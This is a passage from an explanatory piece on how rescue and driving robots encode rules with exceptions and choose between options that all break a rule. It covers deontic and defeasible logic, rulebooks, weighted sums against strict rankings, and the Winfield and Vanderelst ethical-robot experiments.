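Troquard and colleagues translate such rules into classical logic, which lets standard software work out the robot's obligations. They translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens if B is true. Many people also take "unless" to mean that A is false if B is true. When told that Ana will attend a meeting unless she is in Rome, they assume that she will miss it if she is in Rome. The sentence does not strictly state this, because the speaker can add without contradiction that she might then attend remotely. Similarly, "do not enter unless someone is inside" does not settle what the robot should do if someone is inside. Adding "in which case C" to the rule settles this, because it adds "if B, then C".

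Let b stand for "the robot has reached the boundary", v for "a person is inside" and x for "there is an explosion risk". Let n, e and c stand for the obligations not to enter, to enter and to call. Leaving out the time limits, the nested reading becomes:

- if b and not v, then n;
- if b and v and not x, then e;
- if b and v and x, then c.

Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing in a footnote and note that a similar analysis works for it. It gives:

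- if b and not v and not x, then n;
- if b and v and not x, then e;
- if b and x, then c.

The translation makes the difference clear, but a designer could overlook two of its features. First, n and e are separate symbols, and nothing in the logic connects "must enter" with "must not enter". If two rules produced both obligations, the software would not detect a contradiction unless someone had added a line stating that n and e exclude each other.

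The other feature concerns missing information, which can make the same rule give opposite results depending on the software that runs it. Suppose smoke blocks the camera and the robot cannot detect whether anyone is inside. In classical logic, neither v nor "not v" follows from the robot's information, so none of the three obligations in the nested version follows either. If the robot may do whatever its rules do not forbid, it may then enter. Troquard and colleagues also write their rules as logic programs, which treat a statement as false when they cannot derive it. A robot running such a program would treat v as false and stay out.

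Computing time is a smaller worry. Troquard and colleagues prove that checking whether an obligation follows from a set of these rules is, in the worst case, as hard as a class of problems with no known fast general method. But Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical robot to have tens of rules, not hundreds.

### Conditions that hold by degree

So far, explosionRisk has been either true or false, although a gas sensor gives a number and danger increases gradually. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) addresses such conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The paper also replaces "unless" with "if ... then ... else", so the rule's writer must choose the order in which the robot checks the conditions.

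They apply this to the care robot and the curtains. To decide whether a user is dressed, the robot adds up the scores the user has given to each kind of clothing they are wearing and compares the total with a threshold, here 0.8. A user wearing only a hat (0.11) and one sock (0.12) has a total of 0.23 and counts as undressed.

Distress takes more steps. The robot measures heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, and also takes the user's age into account. It works out how well each figure fits labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", and a figure can partly fit two labels at once. A table of rules assigns each combination of labels a distress level D, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. Each rule gets a weight w, equal to the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds. The overall score is the weighted average:

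D* = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

In the worked example, the distress score is 0.635. This is above the 0.6 threshold that Assadi and Inverardi set for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

The method lets designers combine several uncertain signs and requires them to state how much each one counts, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed. The score of 0.635 is slightly closer to the value for medium distress than to the value for high distress, and a threshold of 0.65 instead of 0.6 would have kept the curtains closed. Assadi and Inverardi present the approach as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas, but whoever chooses the threshold settles much of the dilemma in advance. For a rescue robot, the equivalent choice is how much gas is too much when a person may be inside, and a crew might reasonably want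 a different figure for each mission.

### Duties that arise after a breach

A robot might enter the forbidden area when no exception applies, for example because its map is out of date or its brakes fail. The crew will still want it to behave as safely as possible, so they might tell it, "Do not enter, but if you do enter, keep to the marked path." These orders are easy for people to understand but surprisingly hard to express in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

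With O(a) again meaning that the robot must do a, two principles of standard deontic logic cause the difficulty:

- if a cannot happen without b, then O(a) implies O(b);
- O(a) and O(not a) are never both true.

Let e mean that the robot enters the area and p that it drives along the marked path, which lies entirely inside the area. The first order is O(not e). The obvious way to write the second is "if e, then O(p)". If the robot has entered, O(p) follows. But the robot cannot drive along the path without being in the area, so O(e) also follows, which contradicts O(not e). Since anything follows from a contradiction in this logic, the robot would also have a duty to drive into the leaking tank.

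The alternative is to put the whole conditional inside the obligation, as O(if e, then p). This is consistent, but the second order then adds nothing to the first. A robot that stays out automatically satisfies "if e, then p", so the obligation to stay out already implies O(if e, then p). For the same reason, it also implies O(if e, then not p), which is an instruction to leave the path. Once the robot is inside, neither version specifies where it should drive.

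The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published this kind of puzzle in 1963. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming, and in fact he does not go. The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, but standard deontic logic cannot preserve both properties because it treats an obligation as something that holds in every ideal situation. The robot never enters in an ideal situation, so those situations provide no information about how it should behave if it does.

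Later logicians responded with conditional obligations, written O(p | e) and read as "given e, p is obligatory". They rank situations from better to worse. The situations where the robot has entered (e) may all be bad, but some are worse than others, and O(p | e) holds if the robot keeps to the path (p) in the best of them.

The SLEEC language solves part of the problem through its use of time. "Otherwise" introduces a duty that begins when the robot misses an earlier one, as when the drone flies home because it could not sound the alarm. Feng and colleagues' grammar allows "otherwise" only after a required action, however, and not after a prohibition, so designers cannot attach the order about the path to the ban. They have to write a separate rule:

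```
when EnterArea then not LeavePath within 30 minutes
```

This works while the robot is running, because entering triggers the rule whether or not the entry was allowed. It can still cause trouble when designers check the rules beforehand. Feng and colleagues classify a rule as conflicting if behaviour that breaks no rule never triggers it. If the other rules never allow entry, the path rule counts as conflicting, although it may be the most useful rule the robot has after a mistake.

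### Rules that later information can override

An order that applies after a breach, such as "if you do enter, keep to the path", is easily confused with an exception. If someone's life is at stake inside, the exception applies and the robot does nothing wrong by entering. If the robot enters because its brakes failed, it has broken the ban, and the ban still gives it a reason to leave. If a designer wrote the order as an exception, "do not enter, unless you are inside, in which case keep to the path", the ban would stop applying as soon as the robot broke it.

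Defeasible logic is designed for exceptions. Its rules support conclusions that hold only until a stronger rule overrides them, which is a form of the non-monotonic reasoning that McCarthy wanted. The forbidden-area case needs three rules:

1. If the area is marked, the robot normally must not enter.
2. If a person is inside, it normally must enter.
3. If there is an explosion risk, it normally must not enter.

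The designers also state that rule 2 is stronger than rule 1, and rule 3 stronger than rule 2. In a simple version of the logic, the robot accepts a conclusion if some rule supports it and a stronger rule defeats every applicable rule against it. When the robot reaches the boundary, only rule 1 applies, so it stays out. When it detects a person, rule 2 overrides rule 1, and it must enter. If the gas sensor then gives a high reading, rule 3 overrides rule 2, and the robot must stay out again. The conclusion has changed twice without anyone editing a rule. Without this ranking, the robot could draw no conclusion about entering once rules 1 and 2 both applied.

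Townsend and colleagues draw on philosophical work that distinguishes two ways to defeat a reason. The first is to supply a reason for the opposite action, as when a person inside gives the robot a reason to enter. The second is to break the link between the reason and its conclusion. If workers have sealed the leaking tank, the marking is no longer evidence of danger, but the robot still has no reason to go in. The SLEEC language can express both, using "unless" with a response for the first and without one for the second.

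Getir Yaman and colleagues name defeasible logic as a basis of their language. Defeasible logic can draw a new conclusion whenever the facts change, but a robot following a SLEEC rule checks the rule's conditions at the trigger and then keeps to the selected response. This matters for rescue because the robot's behaviour is easier to analyse in advance, but designers have to supply a new trigger for every change they want it to respond to.

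### Emergency exceptions in air and sea law

All of these notations work from a list of exceptions written beforehand. Laws for human pilots and sailors often allow exceptions without listing them. The US rule for small drones, 14 CFR 107.21, allows the remote pilot to deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations in an "in-flight emergency requiring immediate action", as far as is necessary to meet the emergency. The regulation doesn't list the emergencies, but the pilot must send the aviation authority a written report afterwards if it asks for one.

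The exception for an in-flight emergency may not cover a stranger in danger. The text does not specify who must be at risk, so a pilot could argue that a swimmer drowning below the drone counts. But "in-flight emergency" more naturally means that something has gone wrong with the flight, such as a loss of control or a helicopter in the drone's path. A drone working normally above a drowning swimmer is not obviously in an emergency. The exception also only permits the pilot to break the rules and does not require it. It lifts only the drone rules in that part of the regulations, so it would not override a site owner's ban or a fire crew's order to keep out.

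Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations at sea requires sailors to consider all dangers of navigation and collision and "any special circumstances" that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The rule does not specify whose danger, so a ship that turns the wrong way to avoid running over a swimmer seems to fit the wording well. Under Rule 2(a), nobody is excused for neglecting a precaution that the special circumstances required, so a captain who follows the steering rules to the letter can still be at fault. A robot that follows only its written rules has no equivalent duty.

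Rule 2(b) may excuse a ship for breaking a steering rule, but it does not require anyone to pick the swimmer up. That duty comes from Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to make captains help any person found at sea in danger of being lost, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Like the worked rule, it combines a duty to rescue with an exception for serious danger. But the captain decides on the spot what counts as serious, while the robot's designers have to choose a sensor and a threshold before they know who is inside.

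## How does a robot choose when every option breaks a rule?

Designers can write an "unless" clause for a conflict they foresee, but rules from different sources can conflict unexpectedly. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore. One official driving handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly in a narrow lane beside such a line, a self-driving car cannot pass without breaking one of these rules. Most research on this problem concerns cars, but the same methods can compare a rescue robot's possible routes.

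### Asimov's circling robot

The best-known ranked rules for robots come from fiction. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, gives three laws:

1. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so would break either law above.

In the story, two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. One of them, Donovan, sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Five hours later it has not returned, and they find it running in circles around the pool.

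As worded, the laws should prevent this. An order outranks self-protection, so Speedy should fetch the selenium even if the trip destroys the robot. But in Asimov's robots the laws act as forces whose strength can vary. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in Speedy because the model was expensive, and Donovan had given the order casually, which made the Second Law weak. Corrosive gas leaks from the ground near the pool, so the danger increases as Speedy approaches. Speedy stays on the circle around the pool where the two forces are equal. It fulfils neither law, since it brings back no selenium and the gas is already making it limp.

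The engineers throw down a chemical that releases more gas. Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas clears, because changing the strength of one force only moves the point of balance. Finally the other engineer, Powell, walks out into the deadly sunlight. The First Law overrides both forces, and Speedy carries him to safety. Asimov's robots therefore give the First Law strict priority but weigh the other two against each other.

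Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that the conversation was more at fault than the laws. If Donovan had told Speedy that lives depended on the selenium, the First Law would have applied from the start. Their reading is fair, but better communication would not settle every conflict under these laws. The First Law forbids both injuring people and failing to save them, and does not rank one above the other. In the flooded plant, entering the marked area might cause an explosion that injures the named worker, while staying out might let the second person die.

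### Putting a number on a breach

A robot choosing between options that all break rules needs to know how badly each one breaks them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for doing this, which the researchers used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Their method defines a rule as a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if x obeys the rule and higher for worse breaches.

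How the designer scores violations affects what the machine does once it has to break a rule. If a car scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that must speed gets the same score whether it speeds slightly or a lot. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least brake. Their method always selects an option, so if every outcome is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

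An unsuitable score can cause dangerous behaviour by itself. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to score lane departures in a simulation where a car had to make way for an ambulance. One score measured how long the car was outside its lane but not how far, and with that score the car drove off the road and did not return. With the other scores, it moved aside and then came back.

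### Three routes to a victim

Suppose a robot has to reach a victim on the far side of a forbidden area. The victim will survive for 10 minutes, and the robot has three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Metres inside the area | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | Survives |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | Dies |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | Survives |

One way to choose is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Here the cost of a route could be its minutes, plus w for every metre inside the area, plus 100 if the victim dies. The weight w is the number of minutes that the designer would accept to avoid one metre of intrusion. The costs are:

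- route 1: 4 + 10w;
- route 2: 12 + 100 = 112;
- route 3: 9 + 2w.

Route 1 has a lower total than route 3 if 4 + 10w is less than 9 + 2w, which means w is below 0.625. Route 3 has a lower total than route 2 if 9 + 2w is less than 112, which means w is below 51.5. The robot therefore takes route 1 for w below 0.625, route 3 for w between 0.625 and 51.5, and route 2 for w above 51.5.

A designer who sets w at 60 to make the area "really forbidden" has decided to let the victim die rather than have the robot cross two metres of it, though the number 60 doesn't make this obvious. The value of 100 for a death affects the choice just as much. If it were 1,000, the robot would take route 3 for any w up to 501.5.

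The alternative is a lexicographic order, which works like a dictionary. The robot compares two routes on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. If the designer ranks life first, then intrusion, then time, and scores a death as 1, the routes have these scores:

- route 1: (0, 10, 4);
- route 2: (1, 0, 12);
- route 3: (0, 2, 9).

Route 2 scores worst on life, and routes 1 and 3 tie. Route 3 scores better than route 1 on intrusion, so the robot takes route 3 without using any weights. This choice depends on the order of the rules. With intrusion first, the robot would take route 2, and with life first and time second, it would take route 1. The choice also depends on the scoring. If the designer scored intrusion as yes or no instead of in metres, routes 1 and 3 would tie on it, and the robot would take route 1 because it is faster.

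Engineers call the general approach minimum-violation planning. The planner searches for the course of action that breaks the rules least, given their scores and priorities. Halder and colleagues intend it for situations where an ordinary planner can't find a way to obey every rule. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks a rule on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve it first. If neither does, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

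### Why weights cannot replace a ranking

In the three-route case, any w between 0.625 and 51.5 selects the same route as the ranking, so a designer might choose 10. But suppose debris blocks routes 1 and 3, and the only other fast route takes 5 minutes with 60 metres inside the area. The ranking would still send the robot through the area. With w at 10, however, the new route totals 605, against 112 for route 2, so the robot takes route 2 and the victim dies.

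A larger penalty for death would fix this example, but a longer intrusion could still outweigh it. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues explain in *Lexicographic Descent* that, except in special cases, a large enough gain on a lower-ranked rule can outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked one in any sum with finite weights. When scores can take any value, no formula that gives each option a single number can reproduce a strict ranking of two or more rules.

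Weighted sums can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth route takes 7 minutes with 6 metres inside the area. Its weighted sum is lower than route 1's only if w is above 0.75, and lower than route 3's only if w is below 0.5, so no value of w selects it. The strict ranking does not select it either, because route 3 has less intrusion. A crew that wanted the fastest route with no more than 6 metres inside would have to state that limit as a rule.

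### Rules that nobody has ranked

A lexicographic order requires the designer to rank every rule against every other, including rules that people disagree about or have never compared. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks do not. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a relation "at least as important as" that meets two conditions:

- every rule is at least as important as itself;
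- if a is at least as important as b, and b is at least as important as c, then a is at least as important as c.

For any two rules, therefore, either one outranks the other, they have equal rank, or they are unranked, which means that neither is at least as important as the other.

Under the rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranking rule. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single line, this gives the lexicographic order. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank.

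Suppose the designer of the three-route robot ranks life above both intrusion and time, but doesn't rank those two against each other. Routes 1 and 3 both beat route 2 because route 2 lets the victim die. Route 1 does not beat route 3, because it involves more intrusion and does no better on any higher-ranked rule. Route 3 does not beat route 1 either, because it is slower. The robot may therefore take either route 1 or route 3.

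In Censi and colleagues' example, a car comes up behind an obstacle. It can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and taking a short path last. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of obstacles fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. If a designer later ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, and with the opposite ranking it crosses the boundary.

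Leaving rules unranked lets a public authority settle only the priorities it cares about. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the main priorities after public debate and developers fill in the rest. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A fire service could therefore use these changes to adapt a national rulebook to its own robots without undoing the national priorities. The guarantee does not cover adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom.

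*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) applies the same idea to law. It sorts legal concerns into ranked groups and leaves the concerns within each group unranked, so that a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another. Developers may still make such trades, but only as additional choices of their own. If they also leave two concerns unranked, the outcome will depend on a detail of the software, as with the unranked orders in the flooded plant.

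Rankings can also protect the wrong party. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the object. A rescue robot's designers could similarly put avoiding deaths the robot causes above preventing other deaths. This would settle the case that Asimov's First Law leaves open, and some people would defend it on moral grounds. It would also suit a manufacturer worried about lawsuits, and the rulebook would be the same for either reason.

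### When the robot is not sure that anyone is there

So far the robot has known there is a victim. Suppose instead that its thermal camera has picked up a faint signal with a 1% chance of being a person. If any chance of a victim counts, route 2 still loses to route 3 on the life rule, because a 1% risk of a death is worse than none, so the robot enters the forbidden area. It would do the same if the chance were one in a million, or if the only fast route ran through 500 metres of the area, because it compares intrusion only between routes that tie on the life rule.

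When scores vary continuously, a strict ranking lets a tiny difference on a higher rule outweigh a large difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two options with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first option wins by 0.001 on the higher rule, although it does far worse on the lower one. In practice, two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk to life, so the lower rules would hardly ever matter.

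The simplest fix is a threshold below which the robot ignores risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) replaces each score with max(risk − γ, 0), where γ is the risk the designer will accept. If the risk is the chance of a death and γ is 5%, a 1% signal gives every route a score of zero on life, and the robot takes route 2 because it has no intrusion. With a 6% signal, route 2 scores 0.01 on life and the robot takes route 3.

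However, risks below the threshold no longer count at all. If robots detected 25 separate signals, each with a 4% chance of being a person, they would ignore all of them, although on average one would be a real victim.

Expected values, which multiply each outcome by its probability, do not help a strict ranking, because the expected number of deaths on route 2 is 0.01, which is still more than zero. They do help a weighted sum, which becomes 12 + 100p for route 2 if p is the chance that the signal is a person. Route 3 then has a lower sum than route 2 if w is below 1.5 + 50p. With w at 10, the robot enters once p exceeds 17%. Its caution changes gradually with the evidence, but the designer has given up the strict priority of life and must again decide how many metres of intrusion a life is worth.

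A designer could instead limit the intrusion, for example to 5 metres, and rank this limit above saving a life. A false alarm could then never send the robot deep into the area. But if route 1 were the only fast route, the robot would leave the victim to die even if someone were certainly there. Letting the limit rise with the probability of a victim would reduce this problem, but it would bring back the exchange rate between metres and lives that the ranking was meant to avoid.

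The repairs lead to different choices among the original three routes:

| Method | 1% chance of a victim | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Route 3 | Route 3 | Route 3 |
| Ranking that ignores risks up to 5% | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 3 |
| Weighted sum with w = 10 | Route 2 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
| Ranking with a 5-metre limit | Route 3 | Route 3 | Route 3 |

Every method except the strict ranking also needs a number that somebody has to choose. The 5% threshold and the weighted sum depend on the detector's probabilities being roughly right. If one in ten of the signals that the detector rates at 1% is actually a person, a 5% threshold will exclude real victims.

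Halder and colleagues fix the ranking by grouping scores into intervals and treating scores in the same interval as equal. This can reverse the order of two options. In one of their examples, two manoeuvres around a broken-down vehicle make almost the same progress. The strict ranking favours the one that gets slightly further, while the ranking with intervals favours the one that strays less from its lane.

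Fixed intervals are still safer than a rule that treats any small difference as a tie. Suppose route A has a 1.6% risk of a death and no intrusion, route B has a 0.8% risk and 5 metres of intrusion, and route C has no risk and 10 metres of intrusion. If differences of less than one percentage point count as ties, A beats B and B beats C on intrusion, but C beats A on risk, so the robot has no best route. Rulebooks prevent such circular preferences, as *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) notes.

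### How the measure of risk changes the choice

Designers must also decide how to summarise a range of possible outcomes, and Wongpiromsarn shows with an invented example that this choice can matter as much as the ranking. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows at all, there is a further 0.9% chance that someone steps out because they think it is giving way. If it brakes hard, there is another 1% chance on top of that.

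The collision score is the square of the car's speed on impact. If the car keeps its speed, a collision scores 225 and has a 0.1% chance of happening, so the expected score is 0.225. If the car slows gently, a collision scores 175, but its chance rises to 1% and the expected score to 1.75. Slowing gently therefore lowers the worst-case score but raises the expected score. Stopping hard or moving one metre out of the lane prevents a collision.

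Avoiding collisions always ranks first, but any of the four options can come out best. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed, since this breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts only a smaller chance, the car stops or moves over, depending on how much straying from the lane the designer tolerates. Slowing gently is best if the designer looks at the worst case and sets the threshold between 175 and 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best for everyone. A rescue robot faces a similar choice if its approach might make a frightened victim move towards the danger.

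### Planners that compute a ranking

The standard way to compute a strict ranking is to take the rules one at a time, which is slow when there are many. The planner finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, keeps only the options that achieve it, and then repeats the search for the next rule.

Halder and colleagues combine each option's scores on the ranked rules into a single number. They sort each score into an interval, then write the interval numbers side by side in binary, with the most important rule on the left. Two options can then be compared as whole numbers, and the most important rule on which they differ decides the result, just as 300 is larger than 299 because of its first digit. A single number can represent this strict ranking because the intervals leave only a limited number of values. The result that no single number can do so applies to continuous scores.

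The tests of the method covered 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ranked rules, including avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances and keeping to a schedule. The method took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule search. The rule-by-rule search also failed to find any plan in 51.3% of the scenarios, but where both succeeded, their plans were almost equally good. A planning step in these tests was 0.2 seconds long, so the method would need to be faster to replan at every step on the road, though a slow robot in a ruined building has more time.

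Penlington and colleagues keep a weighted sum but shrink the weights of the less important rules as the search proceeds, so all the rules influence the search early on and the more important ones dominate later. They compared this with the rule-by-rule search in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, using five ranked rules. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In two of the others, the car left the road and stopped there under the rule-by-rule search, because the search had settled on a poor solution for one rule that the later searches could not undo.

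In a harder test, another vehicle cut in ahead of the car and joined a traffic jam. Penlington and colleagues ran 15 versions, and their method did better than the rule-by-rule search in 13, usually by changing lanes while the search left the car stuck behind the traffic. On average, though, their method scored worse on the top rule, which covers collisions and keeping a safe distance, at 0.0038 against 0.000056 for the search. Both figures are small, but a method meant to put safety first should not do worse on safety. Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that the solver needs careful tuning.

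In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) first require the car to obey every rule. If no control signal can do this, their program relaxes groups of rules, starting with the lowest priority, until it finds a signal that obeys the rest. The program can also judge a completed drive, which fails if the program finds an alternative that breaks the rules less. An accident investigator could use such a check to verify that a rescue robot followed its ranking of rules, but this would not validate the ranking itself.

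### Raising the priority of an urgent task

A fixed ranking sets the same priorities for every mission, but a crew may want a robot to accept more disruption when lives are at stake. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) propose a planner whose goals can move up and down the ranking. They call the goals' position the robot's morality level, which falls as the goals move up.

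Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its next is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. The result depends on where the goals stand:

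- At level 3, the goals come last, so the robot asks the person to move.
- At level 2, which might suit a delivery to an operation in progress, the goals come above not annoying people, so the robot sounds the horn unless it is near a theatre.
- At level 1, the goals would come above safety, and the robot would sound the horn even beside a theatre.

Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3. A rescue robot could work in the same way, with "do not cause an explosion" always at the top and "reach the victim" moving above "stay out of the marked area" in an emergency. With a strict ranking like this, Donovan could have sent Speedy straight to the pool by moving his order up. Making the order more forceful would only have moved Speedy's circle closer to the pool, unless the order became strong enough to overcome the danger altogether.

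The planner can also explain its choices simply, because one value or set of values always decides between two plans. But it treats each value as either satisfied or not, so it would not distinguish 2 metres of intrusion from 10 unless the designer wrote separate rules for them. It also assumes that the robot knows its surroundings completely and that only its own actions change them, which is seldom true at a disaster. Comparing two given plans is quick, but finding the best plan, or even showing that the values conflict, can take impractically long in the worst case. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a robot when they published it.

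## What have robots built to rescue by rule done in experiments?

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a rule much like Asimov's First Law and tested whether it could keep other robots from falling into a hole. It succeeded every time when one robot was at risk, but when two were at risk it often saved neither.

### A robot that blocks the way to a hole

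The robot relies on a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Before each move, the software tries out the available moves, predicts where each would leave the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole:

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
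| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the move least dangerous for the human. Here the robot moves forward and to the right and collides with her at low speed, because this keeps her out of the hole.

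The real experiment took place in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a 60-centimetre square "hole" that existed only in software. The rescuer was called A, after Asimov, and a second robot, H, stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, but had no information about the hole. Every half-second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds into the future.

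On its own, A always reached its goal without entering the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its course and drove into H's path. In every run, H's collision avoidance then turned H away from the hole, and A went on to its goal.

The set-up removed much of what makes rescue hard. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, the designers told A where the hole was, and the simulation ran on a separate laptop. H also reacted to a robot in its path much as A's software predicted, but a frightened person might not. The experiment is good evidence that a simple rule can produce a rescue once a robot has this information, but it doesn't test whether a robot could get the information at a disaster site.

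### How the robot lost both

In a further trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second stand-in, H2. It started as far from the hole as H did, and both drove towards it. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of the 33 runs. A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs A had enough time to save one of them, but it used up the time by wavering:

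1. The simulation predicts that H will fall into the hole, so moves that block H get the best scores and A turns towards H.
2. Half a second later, the software runs the simulation again from the robots' new positions. It keeps no record of the earlier choice.
3. H2 is now in danger too. The two rescues score almost the same, so a small change in position is enough to put H2 ahead, and A turns towards H2.
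4. Each turn costs time, and eventually A can no longer reach either robot before it falls.
5. No move now makes any difference to H or H2. The rule therefore selects a move that is safe for A, and A drives on to its goal.

By 5.7 seconds into one run, A had detected that both others were in danger, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. Its software would have chosen again about ten times in between.

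A succeeded in this trial by chance. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes the simulation detected one danger clearly before the other. A then set off early enough to finish the first rescue, and three times it also reached the second robot.

Starting afresh every half-second made rescue reliable when only H was at risk. The simulation wrongly assumed that H would drive in a perfectly straight line, and the frequent restarts corrected the error as A came closer. But when there were two possible rescues, the restarts made A waver between them. Ranking the rules would not have helped, because both rescues came under the same rule.

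Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should make this choice. This is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of victim, but a weaker reason to let the robot keep changing course, since almost any ethical view prefers saving one person to saving neither. A rule such as "finish the rescue you have started unless the other becomes clearly more urgent" would not require anyone to decide whose life matters more.

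### The ethical layer

Winfield later worked with Dieter Vanderelst on a more general design. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a separate "ethical layer" that contains the simulation and the rules. The layer checks what the robot's ordinary software proposes and can overrule it. One advantage is that engineers can inspect the layer without analysing the rest of the robot.

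They tested it on two Nao robots, which are small humanoids, with one again playing the human. The arena had two marked places, one of which they designated as dangerous. The layer compared up to five destinations for the robot: the two marked places and three points along the human's predicted path. For each destination, it predicted where the robot and the human would end up, and calculated a safety score for each of them from their final distance d, in metres, to the dangerous place:

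safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the human's score is 0.75 or less, meaning the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the layer takes only the human's safety into account. Otherwise it uses the robot's safety and whether the robot is following an order, with more weight on the order.

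In four experiments, the robot behaved as Asimov's laws require. With no order and no human in danger, it turned away from the dangerous place it had been heading for. When the human ordered it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the human was. In the last experiment, the human ordered the robot to one place and then walked towards danger at another. The robot stopped the human before carrying out the order. The human walked at less than half the robot's speed, which made the rescues easier.

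The layer intervenes only if the best option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin to stop small errors in the scores from making the robot switch between options. It might have helped A, because a slight advantage for H2 would not have turned A round once it was on its way to H. But a margin can also prevent a rescue if two people are in equal danger while the robot is busy with another task. Neither rescue would score 0.2 more than the other, so the layer would not interrupt that task.

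*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports a test in which two humans walked towards two dangerous places. In their view, the reasonable course was to stop whoever was closest to danger and then try to save the other. The robot instead went to the slower human, who was further from danger. The layer added the two humans' safety scores and chose the single action with the highest total, so it never evaluated two rescues in a row. The faster human also moved as fast as the robot, so the slower one may have been easier to stop.

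Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this behaviour and accept that people could consider it unethical. They suggest formal checking to remedy it. But the software had followed its specification, so a check would find the problem only if someone had first written down which human the robot should save.

### One changed line of code

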